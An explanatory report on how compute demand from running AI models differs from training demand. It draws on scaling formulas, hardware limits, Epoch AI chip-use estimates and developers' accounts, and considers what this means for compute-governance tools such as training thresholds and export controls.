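# Computing demand from running AI models, and what it means for compute governance

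## What are training, inference and compute governance?

Compute is the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI), measured either as operations performed or as the capacity of the available chips. Its two uses are training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A modern language model has billions of parameters. Inference is running the trained model to produce an output, such as an answer or a steering command. Compute governance means governing AI by controlling computing power or using information about it.

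Most proposals for compute governance were designed for training, particularly for a few very large training runs by frontier developers, the handful of companies that build the most capable general models. But much of the world's AI compute is used for inference, which means running finished models. Whether rules designed for training also suit inference depends on how the two differ technically.

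### From raw text to a product

Frontier developers rarely publish the details of a training run, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents nearly every step in building a language model with 32 billion parameters.

The first and largest step is pre-training. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. After each batch of text, the software adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Olmo 3 processed 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. That took 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100s (a widely used data-centre chip) and another 35 days on 1,024 of them. Two more short stages, one with a lot of mathematics and code and the other with many long documents, brought the total to about 47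 days.

After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training makes it better at following them. The Olmo team trained its model on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the software adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. These three stages took about nine days. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for 21 more days on 224 chips. This extension used about 12 percent as many chip-hours as the 5.5-trillion-token run.

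Deployment means putting the trained model to use, for customers, inside a firm or in a machine. The parameters normally stay fixed from then on. The Allen Institute published Olmo's parameters, which makes Olmo an open-weight model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without having to report how much they use it. Companies that keep their parameters private sell access to their models, often at a price per token.

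### How much computing each stage takes

The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind neural networks consist of. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived two approximations for the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. For a transformer with N active parameters:

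- training on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP
- processing one token afterwards takes about 2N FLOP

*CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, explains that the 2 comes from one multiplication and one addition for each parameter in the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, because the software must compute corrections for both the parameters and the inputs to each layer, so the total is 6. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* likewise states that a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting model performance, still uses the factor of 6.

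For Olmo 3, the first formula gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second gives about 6.4 × 10¹³ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens, so pre-training took as much compute as about 16 billion such answers. Running a model has used as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on (3D), which is 16.5 trillion for Olmo 3. Whether a model reaches or passes that point depends on how much people use it.

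The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. The number of operations per token depends on the parts used, but the whole model must be held in memory. The model must also compare each new token with the earlier text. Kaplan and colleagues left these operations out because they worked with contexts of 1,024 tokens. By their formula, the omitted operations equal the 2N term once the context reaches twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network). For a width of 5,000, that is 60,000 tokens, well within what current systems handle. Designers can reduce the extra computation, as in Olmo, where three of every four layers compare each token with only the last 4,096, but for long tasks 2N is still closer to a minimum than an estimate.

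### Inference before deployment

Deployment always involves inference, but developers also run a great deal of it before a model has any users. For Olmo's preference tuning, an existing open-weight model, Qwen 3 32B, generated the better answer to each of 200,000 prompts, and a much smaller Qwen model generated the worse one. In reinforcement learning, Olmo itself generated responses to roughly 100,000 prompts, and Qwen 3 32B judged those that no simple rule could check. Testing the intermediate versions of Olmo required further inference.

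Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference-during-training from inference-at-deployment. His clearest example of the first is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which began with no knowledge of the game beyond its rules. It played 29 million games against itself, running its network thousands of times to search for good moves, and the developers trained the network to predict what the search would choose. Inference therefore produced nearly all of its training data. Ord thinks it is not at all clear whether language models can improve as much by the same method.

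Recent reinforcement-learning systems use inference as part of training, but run it on separate machines. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a set-up of four servers with eight chips each. One server trains the model, while the other three generate 672 attempts at a time and receive the updated parameters after every training step. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same division, with a small group of machines for training and a larger group for inference. Someone who looked only at the generating machines would see inference and might wrongly conclude that the model was already in service.

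### What the hardware has to do

The chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results. When Olmo was trained, each chip processed part of a batch of about 8 million tokens, and the chips had to combine their results before the next adjustment of the parameters. This happened more than 600,000 times in succession. Because one slow connection delays the whole run, developers put the chips in one place, link them with fast networks and dedicate them to the run for weeks. Better methods for training across distant sites could loosen this requirement, though they would still have to handle the constant exchange of results.

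Inference divides more easily. One user's request does not depend on another's, so a provider can run copies of a model in different cities, and Ord expects growth in inference-at-deployment to reduce the need for very large single sites. There are limits to this. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that the largest models no longer fit on one chip, so even a single copy needs several chips that exchange small messages quickly. Users also expect a response within seconds. (Overnight jobs, such as sorting a company's archive, are more forgiving.)

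The less obvious difference is in memory. A language model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, a phase called prefill, which resembles training and keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode, and for each token the chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory again. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the limit that engineers use:

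attainable rate = the smaller of (peak operations per second) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. Decode performs only about two operations for each byte of parameters it fetches, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), so its speed is nearly always limited by memory bandwidth rather than by how fast the chip can compute.

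Olmo shows how large the effect can be. The model occupies 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Ma and Patterson's memory figures for the H100 imply a bandwidth of at most about 4,100 gigabytes per second. A chip serving one user must read the whole model for each token, so it could generate at most 64 tokens a second. In training, each H100 processed 1,960 tokens a second, and each token took three times as many operations. Serving one user therefore takes roughly 1 percent of the arithmetic per second that the chip sustained in training.

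Providers avoid much of this waste by batching, which means generating tokens for many users each time the chip fetches the parameters. Batching helps less in long conversations, because the chip must also re-read a stored record of each user's text so far, and that record can grow as large as the model. Memory bandwidth has also improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson report that between 2012 and 2022, Nvidia's chips became 80 times faster at one standard kind of arithmetic, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. Peak operations per second, which US export rules use in a measure called total processing performance, are therefore a better guide to a chip's value for training than for generating text.

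The same decoding bottleneck probably explains much of the three-to-one split of chips between generation and training in *FlashNext-RL*. Generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, so if the system trained once on everything it generated, generation would account for a quarter of the arithmetic. Generation occupied three-quarters of the chips, though waiting for software tools to respond may account for some of that.

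### Why compute became a policy lever

The most developed argument for governing AI through compute is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), written by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutions. The paper first notes that more training compute has reliably produced more capable models, and that the compute used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. It then identifies four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models.

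Large computing clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its building needs permits and a grid connection. Satellite images can reveal such a site, but not what its chips are computing.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can refuse others access to it. In addition, two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Published algorithms have neither feature, and the US government tried unsuccessfully to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

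Compute can be measured, since inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations per second each performs, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of research talent.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. Nvidia at the time had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. A government that can influence one of these firms can affect most of the world's supply. Sastry and colleagues describe this concentration as a market condition that could change.

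All four hold best where many chips are in one place. That includes large-scale inference for a popular chatbot, which runs in the same sort of data centre as training, but not a single copy of a model running on a few chips. Partly for this reason, Sastry and colleagues prefer to intervene earlier, at training. They argue that rules on deployment alone would fail against the worst dangers, because thieves can steal a model and run it secretly, and because some harms, such as the design of a pathogen, do not require wide use.

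This is a good argument for monitoring training, but compute governance is a weaker tool for deployment. The paper acknowledges that it will be less effective for small deployments and recommends exempting small-scale computing altogether. It predicted that chips in phones and similar devices would run many models, though not the most powerful ones. Inference compute is also harder to measure. A training run ends with a total that a regulator can assign to the model, but the total for inference keeps rising as the model is used. If the model is open-weight, that total is spread across owners who may not know of one another.

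Governments and researchers have built four main instruments on these properties:

- A training-compute threshold places legal duties on a model or its developer once training has used more than a set number of operations.
- Export controls forbid the sale of advanced chips, or of the machines that make them, to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it.
- Cloud oversight obliges companies that rent out computing power to identify their large customers, keep records and in some proposals report to the state.
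- Verification uses inspections, chip registries or outside signals such as power use to check whether a company or country is keeping to agreed limits.

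## Who uses the world's AI computing power, and for what?

How far any of these instruments reaches depends on who uses the chips and what they run on them. People often confuse the share of the world's AI compute that frontier developers use with the share that goes to training and research rather than inference. Frontier developers do a great deal of inference (OpenAI serves around a billion users), and companies far from the frontier train their own models, so a large share for frontier developers would not mean a large share for training.

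Most of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales, ownership and use from company disclosures, press reports and satellite images. In October and November 2026, Anthropic's filings for a stock-market listing added figures from the company's own accounts.

### How many chips there are

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) measures AI chips in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is the number of 8-bit operations it can theoretically perform per second, divided by the figure for Nvidia's H100 (1,979 trillion). One of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips counts as about 2.5 H100s. Because the unit ignores memory bandwidth, it describes a fleet's capacity for training better than its capacity for inference. Epoch counts only data-centre chips, not those in phones, cars or robots.

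Epoch AI estimates sales by chip type and quarter. For example, it estimates that Nvidia sold about 681,000 H100s and closely related H200s in the last three months of 2024, with a range of 580,000 to 797,000. Its estimates for some other suppliers are weaker. It has no revenue model for Huawei, and warns readers not to take its error ranges for Huawei's chips too literally. Across all the major designers, computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia's chips make up over 60 percent of the total, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest.

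Suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of these were running, because data centres need time to install what they buy. About 16 million were operating at the end of the year if the delay between sale and use was three months, or about 12 million if it was six. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks, which supports the higher estimate. But Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chips, some time before any cloud company receives them, which would make the total delay longer.

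### The five largest users

AI companies often use chips that other companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth, but both also use their chips for purposes other than frontier models, and Google rents many of its chips to outside customers. Epoch AI therefore estimates use separately from ownership. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives its estimates for December 2025 with 90 percent intervals, which are ranges that Epoch thinks have a 90 percent chance of containing the true value.

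| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval | Share of 16 million operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

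The last column divides each median by Epoch's higher estimate of the operating stock. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of that stock. If only 12 million H100-equivalents were operating, the share would be 51 percent. That is probably too high, because a longer delay between sale and use would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta. Epoch concluded in May 2026 that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The September figures are consistent with this, though the share could be close to half if installation is slow.

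The evidence behind these estimates varies widely in quality. It is best for OpenAI, which has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases each year resembled Nvidia's overall sales at about that time. If every chip were an H100, which draws about 1,450 watts including its share of the server and other equipment, 1.9 gigawatts would run 1.3 million of them. Epoch's estimate is higher because Blackwell chips do about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as H100s for about 1.4 times the power. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about whether OpenAI's figures include cooling and other overheads. As a check, Epoch also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and typical rental prices, and got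 1.64 million.

Anthropic had made no such disclosure, so Epoch relied mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A competitor's estimate is less reliable than a disclosure. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing that year. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips. An Amazon campus in Indiana, which reports widely describe as built for Anthropic, provides physical evidence for part of the total. Epoch estimates that it held about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

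It is hard to estimate how much computing power Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use, because Epoch has a fair idea of how many chips their parent companies own but not of how the companies divide them internally. Epoch also has no firm definition of frontier AI that separates it from other AI, such as the models behind a video generator.

Models run on another company's service also complicate the accounting. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own cloud. Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for that compute and booked at most a fifth of the revenue, so Epoch leaves it out of OpenAI's total. Including it could raise that total by up to about 25 percent. Anthropic does pay for the compute when Amazon, Google or Microsoft offers its Claude models, so Epoch includes that compute, which makes up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total. Adding the Microsoft compute to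 OpenAI's total would raise the five developers' combined share of the higher operating stock from 38 to 41 percent.

The market also changes quickly, so the table is only a snapshot. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which changed who used the chips without moving them.

### What runs on the other chips

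Epoch lists likely uses of the compute outside the five developers but does not attempt a full breakdown. Smaller language-model companies train and run their own systems, and many firms run open-weight models. Other chips are used for images, audio and video, for biology and for robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also develop large models, though Epoch does not know on what scale.

Recommender systems, the models that choose which posts, videos and advertisements each person sees, are probably among the largest uses of AI computing power. At Meta they are large transformers, like most language models, and they run whenever someone opens Instagram or Facebook. Third parties estimate that Meta split its computing power about evenly between frontier AI and recommenders in mid-2025. Epoch AI thinks the share for frontier AI may have grown since, after Meta invested heavily in its new laboratory.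 Even so, Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch's median estimate for the laboratory is 1.0 million. The remaining 1.3 million or so is about the size of Anthropic's whole fleet, though some of those chips were not yet installed.

Meta has a strong commercial reason to spend so much on AI recommendations. It credits them with much of a 5 percent rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30 percent rise in time spent on Instagram videos. Epoch reckons that, over several years, the revenue gain could easily reach tens of billions of dollars a year.

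Google has a similar advertising business and a large cloud business. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said the company expected to allocate about half of its computing capacity to the cloud division in 2025, and Google expected slightly more than half of its machine-learning compute to go there in 2026. The cloud half includes outside companies' workloads and business customers' use of Gemini, Google's frontier model. DeepMind and internal uses such as recommender systems share the other half. Epoch guesses that DeepMind-related work takes slightly under half of Google's total.

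Rules for frontier developers would therefore miss much of the world's AI compute, even if they covered everything those developers did. Rules for the owners of large data centres would cover far more, but many of the chips covered would be used to rank videos or serve another company's customers. Epoch expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a larger share of compute over the next few years, so the proportions at the end of 2025 may change.

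### How developers divide their own compute

Developers' accounts usually separate research and development (R&D) from the cost of serving customers. R&D covers final training runs, experiments and the making of training data. The available figures are in dollars:

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference for users | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
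| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at most 34% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The OpenAI figures for 2024 come from investor documents that journalists saw that September, so they include projections for the end of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Assuming three years would lower the inference share only from 26 to 23 percent. The figures also omit Microsoft's spending, which matters more because Microsoft was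 running OpenAI's models for its own products.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. An even split of its reported $16.3 billion cloud bill would be about $8 billion for each. By that estimate, inference spending more than quadrupled in a year, while R&D spending rose by about 60 percent.

Epoch AI took Anthropic's 2025 R&D figure from a press report and calculated the company's inference cost from its gross margin. At a 40 percent margin, revenue of $4.5 billion implies that serving customers cost $2.7 billion. Epoch calls the result somewhat speculative. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, are more reliable because they come from the documents for the companies' January 2026 share offerings. But both companies publish many of their models, and their accounts don't include what other firms spend on running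 them.

Anthropic's IPO filing of October 2026, which is newer than any of Epoch's estimates, shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), at most 27 percent of this went to serving paying customers, compared with at most 44 percent a year earlier. The outlet estimates that serving free users took up to another $640 million, which brings the maximum share for serving all users to 34 percent. The rest went to training, research and Anthropic's internal use of Claude.

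This fall is surprising because Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold over the same period. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that second-quarter revenue was up 1,368 percent on a year earlier, while compute costs were up 300 percent. Revenue is evidently a poor guide to how much inference a company runs. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has had more demand than it could serve, so a shortage of chips may have held down the inference share. Cheaper inference would also lower that share in the accounts.

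The balance may already have shifted again. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Citing the amended filing, Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that about $5.0 billion of this was for capacity under short-term commitments. Anthropic buys such capacity when demand exceeds what its long-term contracts supply, so much of it may have been used to serve customers. Short-term capacity also costs considerably more per unit, so spending is a worse measure of computing than usual. The interim statements are unaudited.

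OpenAI's inference share rose between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's fell between early 2025 and early 2026. Two companies are too few to establish a trend. The split between research and inference also does not reflect a difference in equipment. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it can move capacity from research to customers without buying different chips.

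The accounts also understate inference in the technical sense of running a model for any purpose. When a model generates practice answers during reinforcement learning, or produces data for training another model, the developer books the cost as R&D. Anthropic does the same when its researchers use Claude to write code. A regulator therefore could not use these figures to find out how much compute goes to running models.

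### How much goes into final training runs

Training thresholds concern the compute that goes into a particular model. Much of a developer's R&D compute goes elsewhere. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three companies spent on the runs that produced their released models:

- OpenAI: 9.6 percent of about $5 billion in R&D compute in 2024
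- MiniMax: 22.6 percent of $141 million, from late 2024 to September 2025
- Z.ai: 12.3 percent of $216 million, from mid-2024 to mid-2025

The remainder paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu started from the number of operations in each training run and converted it into money:

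cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the software achieves. For most training, they assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 percent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of Olmo 3's pre-training, would cost roughly $2.2 million on the chip they assumed.

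The OpenAI estimate depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster used to train it than about the number of operations, so it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at the same range of prices. The run would have cost about $130 million with every value at the low end and about $1.2 billion with every value at the high end. The central estimate for all of OpenAI's final runs combined is around $500 million, so the 9.6 percent share is much less exact than it looks. Even $1.2 billion, though, would be less than a quarter of the R&D total.

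MiniMax's higher share also depends largely on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million to train, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent. That figure is too low, because they could exclude Hailuo's training from the calculation but not the research that led to it.

These figures are final training's shares of spending, and its shares of operations are probably higher. Engineers keep the chips busy during a final run, but experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so a dollar spent on research tends to buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training.

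Denain and Wu also consider what the split means for companies that follow the leaders. If most of the cost is finding out what works, a follower can save money by learning from published research or by distillation (training a model to imitate a stronger one), so final runs should take up a larger part of its budget. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai does not fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu rightly draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

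By a rough calculation, the final training runs of the five largest developers would take between 2 and 6 percent of the world's AI compute. This assumes that these developers use 38 percent of operating compute, devote between half and two-thirds of it to R&D, and use 10 to 23 percent of that R&D compute for final runs. The calculation also treats spending as a proxy for chip use and applies figures from three companies to the five developers, only one of which is among the three. Even if the true figure were twice as high, the runs that thresholds were designed to catch would occupy a small part of the world's chips.

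### Why forecasts of inference disagree

Published forecasts of the global split between training and inference differ widely. The consulting firm Deloitte puts inference at about two-thirds of AI compute in 2026, while ABI Research (2026), a market-analysis firm, expects inference to overtake training only by 2033.

The figures differ partly because they count different things. Deloitte's is a share of all AI compute. ABI forecasts the capacity that workloads use in the cloud, in gigawatts, and counts fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular purpose) as training. By 2035 it expects 46 gigawatts of inference, or 56 percent of the total, and 36 of training, including 21 for fine-tuning and nearly 13 for training new foundation models. If ABI compared inference only with the training of foundation models, inference would overtake training before 2033 and reach 78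 percent in 2035.

ABI's starting point is harder to accept. It expects inference to grow by 42 percent a year, and working backward from 46 gigawatts at that rate gives about 2 gigawatts in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 3.3 gigawatts between them at the end of 2025. If they divided their power as they divided their spending, about 1.5 gigawatts of that was already inference, which would leave very little for every other cloud customer in the world. Either ABI counts something much narrower than its description suggests, or its forecast begins too low. (It also gives 42 percent as the growth rate of audio generation, which it calls the fastest-growing kind of inference. Both can be true only if every kind grows at the same rate.)

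Deloitte's figure of two-thirds could be right even though it is higher than the inference share at any developer in the table. If the five largest developers use 38 percent of the world's compute and spend half of it on inference, everyone else would have to spend about 77 percent of theirs on inference for the global share to reach two-thirds. That is plausible for companies that run recommender systems or other people's open-weight models, although recommenders need training too and nobody has measured the actual share.

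There is no audited global breakdown of AI computing power, and adding up company accounts would not produce one. Accounts are in dollars, Epoch's estimates are in peak operations per second and ABI's are in gigawatts, and the same set of chips can divide differently on each measure. A proper count would need cloud companies, recommender operators and frontier developers to report the chip-hours they use for each kind of work. They would also have to agree on whether the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning count as training or inference.

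## Why does demand for running models grow differently from demand for training them?

Training demand comes from a few companies' decisions about their next models. A frontier developer chooses how large a model to train and how much text to train it on, and the run takes the same amount of computing whether ten people or a billion later use the result. Demand for running the model depends on how many people use it, what they ask for and how long they keep using it.

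### What each kind of demand depends on

Frontier developers have increased the compute they use to train language models about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). They used more chips at once, ran them for longer and bought better ones, and the cost of training rose about 3.5-fold a year. Because so few companies train at this scale, one company's decision to delay a model can noticeably change total training compute.

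Training compute can't keep growing at this pace indefinitely. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the largest runs need a rising share of all chips. That share can still grow for now, since final training runs probably use only a few percent of the world's AI compute. To sustain the pace, chip production would eventually have to grow faster, which Epoch AI thinks would require dramatic economic changes, because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

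Inference demand is the product of four quantities:

inference compute per year = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × FLOP per token

Because the quantities multiply, moderate changes in each can produce a large change in the total. If the number of users, tasks per user and tokens per task all double in a year while developers halve the FLOP per token, total demand still quadruples.

A model's users can include software and machines as well as people. Agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task in many steps, can send requests all day, and so can vehicles and robots. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach many companies' models. Agents there first used more tokens than people on 6 February 2026. Since then, agents' use has grown 14-fold to a seven-day average of 7.3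 trillion tokens, while people's use has grown 2.8-fold to 1.4 trillion. The exact ratio may be inaccurate, because OpenRouter guesses whether an account belongs to an agent from signals such as the time between requests, and the venture capital firm that published the figures has invested in OpenRouter. But Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), who test inference hardware, also report that long agent tasks now dominate the traffic on commercial systems.

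Agents also use more tokens per task. Nvidia cites an OpenRouter study of 100 trillion tokens in which a single agent request used 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

Most of those tokens, however, take little arithmetic. More than 85 percent of the agents' tokens on OpenRouter were text the model had already processed and cached. The model must hold this text in memory and re-read it, but doesn't have to process it again. Cached text also accounts for nearly all of the growth in agents' token use relative to people's, so the number of operations has probably risen much less than 14-fold.

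The last quantity, FLOP per token, depends on which model people choose. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 30 and 170 million agents at once on frontier models, or almost 2 billion on cheaper ones. Demand for compute could therefore change more than tenfold if customers switched from one kind of model to the other, even if the number of agents stayed the same.

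### When inference overtakes training

Kaplan and colleagues' formulas imply that inference will have used as much total compute as training once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, whatever the model's size.

Take a small model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

- Training takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
- Each token served takes 2 × 8 billion = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.
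- Inference reaches parity after 7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 1.6 × 10¹⁰ = 45 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI has collected several figures for token volume, some from companies' own statements. At each volume, a single model handling all the tokens would reach 45 trillion in the time shown below.

| Source of the tokens | Volume | Time to reach 45 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2024 | 100 billion a day | 15 months |
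| Meta's 85,000 employees, 2026 | 60 trillion a month | 3 weeks |
| Google, all products, 2026 | 1.2 billion a second | 10 hours |

In reality, each company spreads its tokens over several models. The figures for Meta and Google also include input tokens (Google has not confirmed this, but Epoch thinks it is very likely), while the 3D rule counts only tokens that the model processes, not those read from a cache. If 85 percent of Meta's tokens came from a cache, as on OpenRouter, parity would take five months instead of three weeks. Long contexts shorten the time to parity, because they add operations that the 2N approximation leaves out.

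A lightly used model may never use as much computing power to answer requests as it took to train. Some writers have cited BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, as evidence that training dominates. BLOOM's developers measured it under light use. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) calculate from its published emissions that about 137 million requests would have matched the emissions from training. A service that handles billions of requests a day would pass that number within hours.

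### Why heavy use favours smaller models

A developer that expects heavy use has a reason to reduce the computation needed for each token served, even if training then takes more. The usual starting point is the Chinchilla rule, which makes the best use of a fixed amount of training computation by training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. With 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a developer following the rule would train a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. That model would probably perform better than the 8-billion-parameter one, but every token it served would take almost ten times as much computation.

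The rule does not account for inference. A developer can reach the same performance by training a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends. Epoch AI cites estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson that this method can reduce inference compute by up to a factor of 5, but can require up to 16 times as much training.

Using more compute to train a smaller model reduces total compute only if the model is used enough. Suppose the larger model would need 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference over its lifetime, while the smaller one would need 16 for training and 20 for inference. Choosing the smaller model would cut the total from 101 to 36. If the larger model would need only 1 unit for inference, the smaller one would need 0.2, and choosing it would raise the total from 2 to about 16.

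Distillation and pruning (removing parameters that contribute little) also produce smaller models that are cheaper to run. All of these methods lower the FLOP per token in the demand equation, but the lower price may attract enough new use to offset the compute saved.

### Why the two budgets might stay close

Epoch AI uses the same trade-off to argue that developers should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and could cut inference compute to a tenth by using ten times as much for training. Its total compute would fall from 101 units to 20, with no loss of quality. A company that began with 100 units for training and 1 for inference could make the opposite trade and also end up with 20.

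The exchange need not be one for one. Say that multiplying training compute by 10^β lets the developer divide inference compute by 10^α. At the cheapest combination, a very small further shift saves nothing, because the extra training costs as much as the inference it replaces. This happens when α × inference = β × training, which gives:

inference share of total compute = β ÷ (α + β)

The table applies this formula to the estimates that Epoch AI cites. Each row gives the largest factor by which a technique can change training compute, and the opposite change in inference compute that keeps performance the same.

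| Technique | Training | Inference | Implied inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training data | 16× | 5× | 63% |
| Search in game-playing programs | 40× | 40× | 50% |
| Pruning | 10× | 10× | 50% |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 10× | 28× | 41% |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 33% |

The shares range from a third to just under two-thirds. These figures are rough, because the exchange rate at a developer's current position may differ from the average over the full range. But the exchange rate would have to be about ten to one for one budget to be ten times the other, and none of the techniques has a rate near that.

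The argument assumes that developers know in advance how much people will use a model, which they don't. It also leaves out that memory bandwidth constrains inference more tightly than training, and that compute bought later tends to be cheaper. Epoch AI thinks the argument is most likely to fail if the trade-offs run out, because once a developer has made its models as cheap to run as it can, further growth in use would push inference compute well above training compute.

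Company accounts moderately support the argument. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025. Older figures cited by Ellis-Mohr and colleagues are also within the range. Inference accounted for 60 percent of Google's machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021, and Meta reported 65 percent for a language model in 2022. Z.ai's share, 5 percent, is far below the range, but other firms run its open-weight models at their own expense.

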